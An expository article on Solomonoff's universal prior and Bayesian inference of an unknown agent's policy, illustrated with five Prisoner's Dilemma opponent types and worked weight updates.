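# Universal priors over computable hypotheses and the inference of an unknown agent's type

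## What it means to infer an unknown agent's type

A universal prior assigns, before any evidence arrives, a positive probability to every hypothesis a computer program can express. Ray Solomonoff introduced the idea around 1960 as a general theory of prediction. It also bears on the narrower problem of what an observer should expect from another agent whose type it does not know. The agent might be a person, an animal, a trading program or a thermostat. The observer can watch what the agent does, and often has to act in the meantime, but it cannot look inside the agent and has no reliable description of it.

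### History and policy

The observer's evidence is a history, the full ordered record of what both parties have done and seen so far. The observer wants to know the agent's policy, which gives the probability of each next action after every possible history. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in their survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, write this as P(a | H), the probability that the agent chooses action a after history H. The agent is deterministic if its policy gives probability 1 to one action after each history. Otherwise it is stochastic, perhaps because it randomises on purpose or makes mistakes.

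A policy takes the whole history as input, so the definition covers agents that learn. Albrecht and Stone distinguish agents with fixed behaviour, such as one that reacts only to the latest observation, from agents that adapt, but both kinds have a single policy in the sense used here. For example, an agent that turns hostile after a betrayal follows one rule throughout, and that rule depends on whether a betrayal has occurred.

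### A repeated game and five possible opponents

A small game makes these definitions concrete. In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs used from here on (the observer's first, the agent's second), the game looks like this:

| | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Observer cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Observer defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

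Whatever the agent does, the observer earns more in that round by defecting: 5 instead of 3 if the agent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if it defects. The agent faces the same comparison. If both follow this reasoning, they get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the general condition that the temptation to defect alone (5) exceeds the reward for mutual cooperation (3), which exceeds the punishment for mutual defection (1), which exceeds the payoff for cooperating alone (0). These numbers also meet a condition common in the literature that the reward is at least the average of 5 and 0, so two players cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

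When the same two players meet round after round, each can use its current move to reward or punish the other's earlier ones, and the observer's best move comes to depend on whom it is playing. Suppose that the agent is one of five types:

| Type | First round | Every later round |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Always defect | Defects | Defects |
| Fair coin | Cooperates with probability 1/2 | Cooperates with probability 1/2 |
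| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates | Repeats the observer's previous move |
| Grim trigger | Cooperates | Cooperates until the observer has defected once, then defects for the rest of the game |

Only tit-for-tat and grim trigger depend on the history. Tit-for-tat depends on the observer's last move, and grim trigger depends on whether the observer has ever defected. Both choose the same moves as long as the observer cooperates, but they are different policies because a policy also specifies what the agent would do after histories that never occur. The difference matters to the observer because a single defection against grim trigger earns 5 instead of 3 in that round but limits the observer to at most 1 in every later round.

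These five are a small selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* has about two dozen entries, and some are infinite families, such as the players that cooperate with a fixed probability p, one for each value of p. Another entry, Adaptive Pavlov, plays tit-for-tat for six rounds, uses its opponent's responses to sort it into one of five categories, and then plays the best strategy against that category. An observer trying to infer Adaptive Pavlov's type therefore faces an agent that is also trying to infer the observer's type. Adaptive Pavlov had the highest score in a 2005 rerun of a well-known tournament of such strategies.

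### Harsanyi's types

The word "type" comes from game theory and is broader than "policy". A type is whatever about an agent determines its behaviour. In the five-way example the type is the policy itself, but in a richer description it is the goal and beliefs that produce the policy.

The economist John Harsanyi introduced types to escape a regress. For example, two firms might compete on price without knowing each other's costs. The price firm 1 should charge depends on what it believes about firm 2's payoffs, on what it believes firm 2 believes about firm 1's payoffs, and so on, with no natural stopping place. One can in principle represent each layer of belief as a probability distribution over the layer below, but Harsanyi (1967) pointed out in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* that the resulting model is extremely cumbersome.

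His alternative was to imagine a lottery before the game starts, which draws each player from a hypothetical population of individuals of different types. A type includes everything relevant that the player knows and others may not. In the pricing example, this is the player's production costs, financial resources and information about the competitor. Each player learns its own type but not the other's, so its ignorance about the other player becomes ordinary uncertainty about the outcome of a chance event. Both players know the probabilities that governed the draw. A single joint distribution over types therefore replaces the whole tower of beliefs, because a player who knows its own type can use the distribution to calculate what to believe about the other's type, and hence about the other's beliefs.

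This move requires assuming that the players know the true distribution of types. According to *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2016), which cites a conversation with the game theorist Reinhard Selten, this assumption made the idea controversial at the time. An observer facing a stranger doesn't know which types exist or how common they are, so Albrecht and colleagues keep the types and drop the assumption. Their observer guesses a set of types and assigns its own prior probabilities to them. They treat each type as a black-box program that takes in the history and returns probabilities for the next action, and they note that treating types as behaviours is consistent with Harsanyi's original definition.

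To predict the agent's play, the observer needs only a distribution over policies. The agent's beliefs about the observer, including beliefs about what the observer believes, can affect play only through the agent's policy. The distribution therefore accounts for their effects, provided that it includes the policy that an agent with those beliefs would follow.

### Bayes' rule over a list of policies

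Suppose the observer has a list of policies π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, possibly without end, and has given each a prior probability w(π) greater than zero, with the probabilities adding up to one. After it has seen a history H, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each policy:

P(π | H) = w(π) · L(H | π) / [ w(π₁) · L(H | π₁) + w(π₂) · L(H | π₂) + … ]

Here the likelihood L(H | π) measures how well π predicted the agent's actions. It is the product, over all rounds, of the probability that π assigned to the action the agent took, given everything that had happened before that round. The observer's moves enter only as part of the history to which the agent was responding, so they contribute no factors of their own. To predict the next action, the observer averages the predictions of all the policies, weighting each by its new probability.

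The list has to be countable, meaning that one could number its entries 1, 2, 3 and so on. The members of an uncountable set cannot all have positive probability without the total exceeding one. Even the policies that only flip a biased coin form an uncountable set, because there is one for every probability of heads between 0 and 1. One could instead use a probability density, as statisticians often do for a coin of unknown bias, but then no individual policy has positive probability.

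If the agent has one fixed type, and the observer's list includes that type with positive probability, the observer's predictions of the agent's future play eventually become as accurate as one likes. This result comes from 1993 work by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, and *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* extends it. However, an observer can predict perfectly without ever identifying the type. The same paper gives an example with two types that both cooperate after the observer cooperates. After the observer defects, each may switch to defecting forever, one type with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. Suppose the observer starts by considering the types equally likely, defects once, and sees the agent switch immediately. The probability that the agent is the second type rises to five-sixths and stays there, because both types would now always defect. The observer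 therefore predicts every later move correctly but never becomes more certain of the type.

### When the true type is missing

When the list of types is short and hand-picked, the guarantee is only as good as the choice of types. Suppose an observer considers two types, a friendly one that cooperates with probability 0.9 in each round and a hostile one that cooperates with probability 0.3, and gives them equal prior probability. The agent is actually neither type, and cooperates in odd rounds and defects in even ones whatever happens. Over each pair of rounds the friendly type has likelihood 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the hostile type 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so every two rounds multiply the odds in favour of the hostile type by 7/3. After twenty rounds the odds are about 4,800 to 1, and the observer is more than 99.9 per cent sure that it faces the hostile type. Although the agent's pattern is easy to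 predict after six rounds, the observer will keep giving each cooperative move a probability of about 0.3, however long the game lasts.

Bayes' rule generally behaves this way when the truth is not among the hypotheses. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the standard result for a discrete list of hypotheses and repeated random observations, which is that the posterior (the probabilities after updating) concentrates on the hypothesis closest to the truth, provided that one is uniquely closest and all had positive prior probability. The closest hypothesis is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over what really happens, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the probability the hypothesis gave. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) credits the basic result to a 1966 paper by Berk. *Misspecification in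 infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves a version for very large families of distributions, so a richer set of hypotheses does not by itself change the pattern.

This is worse than ordinary error because it doesn't show up in the probabilities. Albrecht and Stone say that one weakness of reasoning with types is that the beliefs cannot express the possibility that the list of types is wrong. Bayes' rule divides each policy's weight by the total, so the posterior probabilities add up to one whether the best policy on the list fits well or only less badly than the others.

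Sometimes the failure is at least visible. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* describes a player whose type is redrawn every round, with equal probability, from two types: one always takes action A and the other always takes action B. An observer that lists only these two types and assumes the player keeps one of them has left out the policy that fits, which chooses between A and B with equal probability each round. The observer will soon see both actions. Each listed type will then have given probability zero to something that happened, so Bayes' rule yields zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

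Short lists of types can still be useful. Albrecht and Stone report a grid-world pursuit task in which an agent did well even though its list lacked the true types, as long as it included sufficiently similar ones. Albrecht and colleagues also provide a statistical test that can detect a wrong list during play. But if the test rejects every type on the list, the observer has no others to replace them. A more ambitious remedy is to start with a list so large that the true policy is very unlikely to be missing.

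### Programs as the list of types

The natural candidate for the set of possible types is the set of all policies that a computer program can carry out. This requires a precise definition of "program", and the standard one comes from Alan Turing's 1936 work. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite number of internal states and an unlimited tape of squares, each holding one symbol. Its program is a finite table of rules. Each rule applies to one state and one symbol under the reading head, and specifies what to write, which way to move the head and which state to enter next.

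The first example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* is a machine that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 without end. On a blank tape it uses only two rules: in state 1, write 0, move right and go to state 2; in state 2, write 1, move right and go to state 1. If 0 means "cooperate" and 1 means "defect", this machine is the alternating agent that the two-type list above could not account for.

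A function is computable if some Turing machine produces its value for every input, however long that takes. A real number is computable if some Turing machine can approximate it to any desired precision. So a policy is computable if some program can take any history and return the probability of each next action to any desired precision. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute anything that is computable at all. If the thesis is right, the computable policies include every strategy that anyone could write as a program in any language. These include all five types in the running example, Adaptive Pavlov, and agents that learn from far longer histories.

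One machine is enough to run them all. A universal Turing machine takes a description of any other Turing machine as part of its input and imitates it, much as a laptop runs whatever software its owner installs. Two symbols suffice for the descriptions, so a program becomes a finite string of bits. Such strings are easy to number: the two strings of length one come first, then the four of length two, the eight of length three, and so on. The computable policies are therefore countable, and Bayes' rule applies to them. (Some strings give programs that run for ever without answering, a complication that anyone who builds a prior on this list has to deal with.)

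The class of computable policies excludes almost every policy in a purely numerical sense, because there are uncountably many policies and only countably many programs. For example, it excludes a coin whose bias is an uncomputable number, though it contains coins whose biases are as close to that number as one likes. The class is also far too broad, because "computable" puts no limit on time or memory, and some of its policies would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. Since the class is infinite, the observer cannot treat all its policies as equally likely, because equal positive probabilities would add up to infinity. Some policies must start with far less probability than others, and a universal prior typically assigns less to policies with longer programs.

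## How a universal prior over computable policies is built

One way to favour short programs is to give each program p the weight 2^(−ℓ(p)), where ℓ(p) is its length in bits, so that each extra bit halves the weight. If every bit string counts as a program, this rule fails because the total weight is infinite. There are 2ⁿ strings of length n, each with weight 2^(−n), so every length contributes 1 to the total.

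### Prefix-free codes and the Kraft inequality

The remedy is to allow only a prefix-free set of programs, in which no program is the beginning of another. The set {0, 10, 11} is prefix-free, while {0, 01} is not, because 0 is the beginning of 01. A machine that reads a prefix-free program from left to right needs no marker to find where the program ends. One can make any set of strings prefix-free by putting as many 1s as the string has bits, followed by a 0, before each string, so that 101 becomes 1110101. This roughly doubles the length of each string, but more efficient codes add far less.

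For any prefix-free set, the weights 2^(−ℓ(p)) add up to at most 1. This is the Kraft inequality. Hutter's lecture course *Universal Artificial Intelligence* proves it by treating each program as the start of a binary fraction. The program 10 then covers the numbers from 1/2 up to 3/4, because their expansions begin 0.10. A program of length ℓ covers an interval of length 2^(−ℓ), and two intervals overlap only if one program is the beginning of the other. The intervals of a prefix-free set therefore do not overlap, and since they all lie between 0 and 1, their lengths total at most 1. For {0, 10, 11}, the total is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1.

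Conversely, for any list of lengths whose weights total at most 1, there is a prefix-free set of programs with those lengths. To construct it, one can cut intervals of the matching sizes from the unit interval, left to right and largest first, and read each program off the binary digits of its interval's left end. The weight 2^(−ℓ(p)) is also the probability that a series of fair coin flips spells out p.

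### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the smallest number of bits that a program needs to make a universal machine U print x and halt:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

Here U is the reference machine, which reads its program p in one direction only and must halt after reading all of p and nothing more. Its halting programs therefore form a prefix-free set. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. K(x) can't exceed the length of x by much, because a program can always contain x in full. Changing the reference machine changes K(x) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x.

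No program computes K. If one did, then for any number m, another program could go through the whole numbers in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first one whose complexity is at least m. That program needs only fixed instructions and a description of m, so its length is about 2 log₂ m bits plus a constant. For large m this is less than m, yet the program prints a number that no program shorter than m bits can print, which is a contradiction.

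One can still approximate K(x) from above by running all programs in parallel and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. This estimate never rises and eventually reaches K(x), but one cannot in general tell when it has, because a shorter program that is still running may yet print x.

### Solomonoff's distribution M

An observer sees a record that keeps growing, so it needs probabilities for the beginnings of sequences. Solomonoff's distribution supplies them with a monotone machine, which reads bits from a one-way input tape and writes bits to a one-way output tape. The machine cannot take back what it has written, and it need never halt. M(x) is the probability that a universal monotone machine U prints a string starting with x when its input is a series of fair coin flips:

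M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all minimal programs p for which U's output starts with x

A program p is minimal for x if U has read exactly p by the time it writes the last bit of x. Counting only minimal programs prevents double counting. If U prints x after reading 0110, the longer inputs 01100 and 01101 are not counted separately. According to *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors*, Solomonoff's original definition had a flaw, which the mathematician Leonid Levin fixed.

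The alternating agent from the previous section produces the sequence 0101…, with 0 for "cooperate" and 1 for "defect". If a 20-bit program makes U print this sequence forever, M assigns the agent's first n moves a probability of at least 2^(−20), about one in a million, however large n is. A fair coin assigns the first 40 moves a probability of 2^(−40), about a million times smaller, and that probability halves with every further move.

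Many other programs contribute to M(x), including some that alternate for forty rounds and then do something else. Hutter links this sum to two old principles. It reflects Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the evidence, because it includes every program that fits. It also reflects Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation, because a program ten bits longer than another contributes about a thousandth as much. The probability that y comes next after x is M(xy)/M(x).

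### The missing probability

M(x0) and M(x1) add up to less than M(x) because some programs print x and then stop, or compute forever without printing another bit. M is therefore a semimeasure, which is a function ν that gives the empty string a probability of at most 1 and satisfies ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1) for every x. In a probability measure, the empty string has probability exactly 1 and the two sides of the inequality are always equal. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, interpret the shortfall as the probability that the string is finite, which for an observer of an agent is the probability that the agent will never move again.

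Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, give a lower bound on the shortfall. After a string of length n, M loses at least a share c · 2^(−K(n)) of its remaining probability, where c is a constant. This is because adding the instruction "stop after n bits" to the front of every program whose output starts with the string lengthens each program by only K(n) bits plus a constant, so the modified programs carry at least that share. The bound is higher after exactly a million moves than after most nearby numbers of moves, because "a million" has a short description.

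One can remove the shortfall by rescaling M(x0) and M(x1) at every step so that they sum to the rescaled probability of x. This keeps their ratio and never lowers the probability of any string, but it makes the distribution harder to compute.

### Approximation from below

A function is lower semicomputable if some program produces estimates that never decrease and that converge to its value. M is lower semicomputable because a program can estimate M(x) by running all programs in turn, a few steps at a time, and adding 2^(−ℓ(p)) whenever a minimal program p finishes printing x. But no general procedure can determine how close the estimate is to M(x), since a program that has printed nothing for a trillion steps may still print x.

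Estimates of M(x) only rise as more programs are found, but estimates of the prediction M(x1)/M(x) can also fall, because the denominator can rise faster than the numerator. Suppose the programs found so far give M(x1) = 6/1024 and M(x) = 8/1024, so the estimated probability of a 1 is 0.75. A 9-bit program then turns out to print x followed by 0, which adds 2/1024 to M(x) alone and lowers the estimate to 0.6. Later, an 8-bit program turns out to print x followed by 1, which adds 4/1024 to both numbers and raises the estimate to about 0.71. Leike and Hutter prove that these conditional probabilities are not lower semicomputable. They are only limit-computable, which means that a program can produce estimates that converge to the right value but may rise and fall on the way. The rescaled version of M is also only limit-computable.

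Deleting every program that eventually stops producing output makes the distribution harder to compute, because determining whether a program will print forever is harder than determining whether it will print one more bit. Leike and Hutter show that, for at least one universal machine, the distribution that remains after the deletion is not even limit-computable.

### The mixture form and dominance

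M averages over programs. A second construction averages over probability assignments, as Bayes' rule does over a list of policies. It starts from the fact that every monotone machine, when its input is coin flips, defines a semimeasure, namely the probability that its output starts with x. For example, a machine that copies its input to its output defines the fair coin. Conversely, every lower semicomputable semimeasure comes from some monotone machine, apart from a technicality about the empty string. A program can list all monotone machines, since each is a finite table of rules, and so it can list all lower semicomputable semimeasures ν₁, ν₂, ν₃ and so on, with repetitions. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, defines K(ν) as the complexity of ν's number in this list. The universal mixture is

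ξ(x) = the sum of 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x) over all ν in the list

The Kraft inequality guarantees that the weights total at most 1. The most important property of ξ is dominance, and its proof takes two lines:

ξ(x) = w(ν₁) · ν₁(x) + w(ν₂) · ν₂(x) + …

ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) · ν(x) for every ν in the list, because no term is negative.

With w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), a hypothesis of complexity 30 bits has a weight of about one in a billion. The mixture therefore gives every string, whatever its length, at least that fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. Wood and colleagues note that this property, called dominance, is enough to prove that a universal prior's predictions converge.

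Any positive weights would give dominance, but the weights 2^(−K(i)) are also at least as large as any other lower semicomputable weights, up to a constant factor. Given such weights w, one can construct a code that describes hypothesis i in about −log₂ w(i) bits, and a program that contains a description of w can decode it. Hence K(i) is at most −log₂ w(i) + K(w) plus a constant, so w(i) is at most a constant times 2^(−K(i)). An observer who prefers w can therefore favour a complicated hypothesis, but only by a factor limited by the number of bits needed to describe w.

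### Equivalent but not equal

For a given reference machine, M and ξ are in general different functions. Each is at most a constant multiple of the other, which is the sense in which textbooks call them equivalent. Wood and colleagues prove a stronger result about the two families of functions. Every program for U consists of a code I(i) that picks out machine number i, followed by an input for that machine. Sorting the sum for M by machine gives

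M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(I(i))) · νᵢ(x) over all i

where νᵢ is the semimeasure that machine i defines. M is therefore itself a mixture over the whole list, but its weights come from the codes U happens to use, which need not be the shortest descriptions. In the other direction, for any mixture with lower semicomputable weights there is a universal machine whose M equals that mixture on every non-empty string. The two constructions thus produce exactly the same set of priors, even though they usually give different members of the set when they start from the same machine.

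The set of semimeasures that dominate all others includes more than the universal mixtures. Wood and colleagues alter a dominant semimeasure so that it loses no probability at the first bit. The result is still dominant, but it cannot be a universal mixture, because a universal mixture must lose some probability after every string.

### Why the list has to include semimeasures

Even if an observer expects the agent to keep moving, the list has to contain more than proper probability measures, because no program can list all the computable measures and nothing else. Such a list does exist as a mathematical object, since there are only countably many computable measures.

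No program can list all the computable measures and nothing else. If one could, mixing the listed measures with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on would give a computable measure, since the mixture could be calculated to any precision from enough of the first terms. A second program could then build a sequence bit by bit, at each step computing the mixture's probabilities that the next bit is 0 or 1 to within 0.01 and writing down the bit that looks less likely. That bit's true probability is at most 0.51, so the mixture gives the first t bits a probability of at most 0.51^t, which shrinks towards zero. But because a program generates this sequence, the measure that gives it probability 1 is computable and has some fixed positive weight in the mixture. By dominance, the mixture's probability for the first t bits can never fall below that weight, which is a contradiction.

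*On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) uses a similar argument to prove more generally that no computable semimeasure dominates all computable measures. Since M and ξ do dominate them, neither is computable. Semimeasures avoid the listing problem because listing them doesn't require checking which machines will keep printing.

### From sequences to policies

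An agent in a repeated game responds to the observer, so its moves do not form a sequence that a program could print in advance. Leike and Hutter describe the extension this requires for environments that respond to an agent's actions. To apply it here, treat the observer's moves as inputs and the other agent's moves as outputs. A policy then becomes a function

ν(x₁ … xₜ ‖ y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

which gives the probability that the agent's first t moves are x₁ to xₜ when the observer's earlier moves are y₁ to yₜ₋₁. For tit-for-tat, the probability of "cooperate, defect" after the observer has opened with a defection is 1, and the probability of "cooperate, cooperate" is 0. The double bar indicates that ν assigns no probabilities to the observer's moves and takes them as given.

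Such a function is a chronological conditional semimeasure if, for any fixed series of observer moves, it is a semimeasure over the agent's moves, and if the agent's moves do not depend on what the observer does later. Without the second condition, the list would include rules such as "cooperate in round 1 if and only if the observer will cooperate in round 3", which an agent could follow only by seeing the future. In Leike and Hutter's setting, the environment responds to an action within the same step, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players choose at once, so the agent's move in a round can depend only on earlier rounds.

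One can picture each policy as a monotone machine with a second input tape, on which the observer's moves appear one at a time. The coin flips on the first tape let the agent randomise. The rest of the construction carries over. The universal mixture over policies is

ξ(x₁ … xₜ ‖ y₁ … yₜ₋₁) = the sum of 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x₁ … xₜ ‖ y₁ … yₜ₋₁) over all ν in the list

It is lower semicomputable, and it dominates every policy in the list whatever the observer does. For a policy that always produces a next output, ν(x₁ … xₜ ‖ y₁ … yₜ₋₁) is the likelihood L(H | π) in the earlier statement of Bayes' rule, and 2^(−K(ν)) replaces w(π).

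As an alternative, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) puts a Solomonoff prior on whole universes that contain the observer, so the observer must predict its own moves as well as everyone else's. Its own choices can then be evidence about other agents. The construction above separates the observer from the agent, so the observer's moves affect its beliefs only through the agent's responses.

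### A prior for the five opponents

For the five types in the running example, imagine a small language with the following codes:

| Type | Code | Length in bits | Weight | Share among the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 000 | 3 | 8/64 | 8/23, or 34.8% |
| Always defect | 001 | 3 | 8/64 | 8/23, or 34.8% |
| Fair coin | 0100 | 4 | 4/64 | 4/23, or 17.4% |
| Tit-for-tat | 01010 | 5 | 2/64 | 2/23, or 8.7% |
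| Grim trigger | 010110 | 6 | 1/64 | 1/23, or 4.3% |

The lengths are invented, but their order is plausible. A constant move needs neither memory nor input, and a fair coin only has to pass on a random bit. Tit-for-tat needs input, and grim trigger needs memory as well. The codes come from cutting intervals from left to right, as in the converse of the Kraft inequality.

The five codes use 23/64 of the total weight. The remaining 41/64 is left for all other policies, including the alternating agent and Adaptive Pavlov. The running example omits those policies and divides each of the five weights by 23/64, so tit-for-tat starts with a probability of 2/23, or about 9 per cent. Before the first round, the mixture assigns cooperation a probability of 13/23, or about 57 per cent. Always cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger contribute 11/23 of that, and the fair coin contributes 2/23, half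 of its own probability.

Always defect starts out four times as likely as tit-for-tat only because its code is two bits shorter, and another language could reverse the order, so these numbers don't measure how common the types are. The prior does give each type a positive probability. By contrast, Hutter points out that with a smooth probability density over rates of cooperation, the hypothesis that the agent always cooperates would still have probability zero after a million cooperative moves.

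### Agents that no program generates

The full list contains many more than five policies, but it still excludes any agent whose behaviour no program can generate. Suppose that an agent cooperates in round n exactly when program number n, on some standard list, eventually halts. Turing proved that no program can decide in general whether a program halts, so the agent's policy has weight zero. As Leike points out, no evidence can raise a hypothesis's weight above zero if it starts there.

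Even so, M predicts this agent very well. Someone who knows how many of the first n programs halt can run them all until that many have stopped, and then knows that the rest never will. Stating that number takes about log₂ n bits, and stating n takes about as many again, so the first million moves can be described in roughly 40 bits plus some overhead. M therefore gives those moves a probability of very roughly 2^(−40) or more, reduced by the overhead. Each move to which M gave a probability of 1/2 or less at least halves the probability of the whole sequence, so there can be only a few dozen such moves, plus a number that depends on the overhead.

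An agent that always makes whichever move has the lower probability under M is a much harder case. It too is uncomputable, because generating its moves would require computing M. An observer who uses M to name the likelier move in each round will be wrong every time. Naming the same move in every round would be right at least half the time, given the right choice of move. However, M's probabilities for the actual moves approach 1/2, because M dominates the fair coin and must therefore give the agent's first n moves at least a fixed fraction of 2^(−n), so the observer ends up treating the agent as a fair coin.

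Hutter defends the exclusion with a general result. Suppose predictions are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Then M's expected total score is at most a constant below that of any computable mixture, even when the source of the data is uncomputable. He concludes that Solomonoff prediction also works in non-computable environments. But the result compares M only with computable mixtures, and there may be agents that none of them predicts well.

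Treutlein (2018), in *A wager against Solomonoff induction*, argues that non-computable universes should have nonzero probability because so much could be at stake in them. Such a universe might contain uncountably many locations where something valuable could exist, so an AI system that used Solomonoff induction might overlook immense amounts of value. This could matter a great deal to someone deciding which universes to care about, but it doesn't help an observer predict a particular agent's next move.

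Enlarging the list to include every limit-computable measure would cover the agent whose moves depend on halting programs. But Hutter proves that no limit-computable semimeasure dominates all limit-computable measures, so no program's guesses could converge to the enlarged mixture. His proof repeats the earlier argument for machines with access to a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that reports whether any given program halts. He also mentions one of the intermediate classes, due to Jürgen Schmidhuber, which is larger than the class of lower semicomputable semimeasures and still contains its own universal mixture.

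The exclusion also affects observers who use universal priors themselves. Since M is uncomputable, an agent that plans with M is in general uncomputable too, so two such agents would be missing from each other's lists. Meulemans and colleagues address this with a reflective oracle, a device that answers queries about the output probabilities of programs that can call the oracle. The oracle lets them use a class that contains every computable universe and also universes containing agents like AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent that plans with a universal prior.

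## How observed behaviour changes the weights

The observer can apply Bayes' rule one round at a time, because the likelihood is a product with one factor per round. After each move, it multiplies every policy's weight by the probability the policy assigned to that move. It needs to divide the weights by their total only when it makes a prediction.

### Four rounds against the five types

C stands for "cooperate" and D for "defect". Suppose the observer plays C, D, C, C and the agent plays C, C, D, C. The table shows the weights of the five types in 64ths, without rescaling them to add up to one.

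| Round | Observer | Agent | Always cooperate | Always defect | Fair coin | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 8 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 23 |
| 1 | C | C | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 13 |
| 2 | D | C | 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| 3 | C | D | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 4 | C | C | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 2 | 0 | 2.25 |

The weight of always defect falls to zero in round 1 because it gave cooperation a probability of zero. The fair coin loses half its weight in every round, whatever the agent does. In round 2 the observer defects, but the agent chooses its move at the same time, so tit-for-tat and grim trigger still predict cooperation and only the coin loses weight. Always cooperate now has two-thirds of the total weight, mainly because its code is short.

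The agent's defection in round 3 eliminates always-cooperate. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both predicted it as a response to the observer's own defection. Because the observer cooperated in round 3, tit-for-tat predicts cooperation in round 4, while grim trigger predicts defection for the rest of the game. The agent cooperates, which eliminates grim trigger. Tit-for-tat now has 2/2.25, or 8/9, of the weight, and the coin has the other 1/9. If both players cooperate for ten more rounds, the odds in favour of tit-for-tat rise from 8:1 to 8,192:1.

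Dividing each total by the one before it gives the probability that the mixture assigned to the agent's move. This was 57 per cent in round 1 (13/23), 92 per cent in round 2, 29 per cent in round 3 and 64 per cent in round 4. Meulemans and colleagues write the update in terms of these probabilities:

new share of π = old share of π × (probability π gave to the move) / (probability the mixture gave to the move)

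A policy's share therefore rises whenever it gave the observed move a higher probability than the mixture did. In round 3, tit-for-tat gave the defection a probability of 1, while the mixture gave it 3.5/12. Tit-for-tat's share therefore rose from 1/6 to 4/7, even though its unscaled weight stayed at 2.

On average, the observer expects a policy's share to stay the same. Before round 3, it thinks that tit-for-tat's share will rise to 4/7 with probability 3.5/12 and fall to zero otherwise, which averages to its current share of 1/6. A quantity with this property is called a martingale, and Leike uses a standard theorem about martingales to show that each share converges with probability 1 if the true policy is on the list. The true policy's share need not converge to 1, however. In the earlier example of two types that both defect forever, it stayed at five-sixths or one-sixth.

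An agent can also apply this update to itself. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that keeps a mixture of policies and reweights them by how accurately each one predicts Self-AIXI's actions. It uses these predictions instead of AIXI's search through all possible future action sequences.

### Allowing for mistakes

After four rounds, three of the five types have zero weight, and no later evidence can raise it. Ruling types out permanently is too harsh if agents sometimes make mistakes. If an agent that plays tit-for-tat defects by accident in round 5, after the observer cooperated in round 4, the weight of tit-for-tat also falls to zero and the coin has all the weight. From then on the observer gives every move a probability of 1/2, even if the agent never makes another mistake. Without the coin on the list, every weight would be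 zero and the posterior would be undefined.

The usual remedy is to give each deterministic type a small error rate ε. The type then makes its intended move with probability 1 − ε and the other move with probability ε, so a wrong prediction multiplies its weight by ε instead of by zero. After the same four rounds, tit-for-tat has weight 2(1 − ε)⁴ because it predicted every move. Always cooperate has weight 8(1 − ε)³ε because it missed one. The shares are:

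| Type | No errors | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 3.4% | 15.1% |
| Always defect | 0 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Fair coin | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| Tit-for-tat | 88.9% | 85.1% | 71.9% |
| Grim trigger | 0 | 0.4% | 1.9% |

The error rate mainly raises the weight of "always cooperate", because the defection in round 3 could now be a slip instead of retaliation. A slip is unlikely, but "always cooperate" started with four times the weight of tit-for-tat.

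With ε = 0.05, an accidental defection in round 5 lowers tit-for-tat's share from 72 to 31 per cent, below the coin's 47 per cent. Ten further rounds of mutual cooperation raise tit-for-tat's share to 82 per cent. Most of the rest belongs to always cooperate, which predicts the same moves as tit-for-tat during those rounds.

An observer who uses the full list of computable policies doesn't need to add noise by hand, because the list already contains a noisy version of each deterministic policy for every computable error rate, as well as policies such as "tit-for-tat, except in round 5". A noisy version starts with less weight because its program must also specify the error rate, but it can soon make up the difference. If an agent slips 5 per cent of the time, the correct noisy policy loses on average about 0.29 bits of weight per round, where losing one bit means halving, while the fair coin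 loses a full bit. A noisy policy whose code is 10 bits longer than the coin's therefore catches up after about 14 rounds.

*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* studies a rule in which the observer adds the probabilities that a type gave to the agent's moves instead of multiplying them. The paper introduces this rule for agents whose type changes during the game. The rule also prevents a single wrong prediction from eliminating a type, but it makes much weaker use of the evidence. In the original four rounds, tit-for-tat would get 2 × 4 = 8 and always cooperate 8 × 3 = 24, so always cooperate would still lead with 47 per cent.

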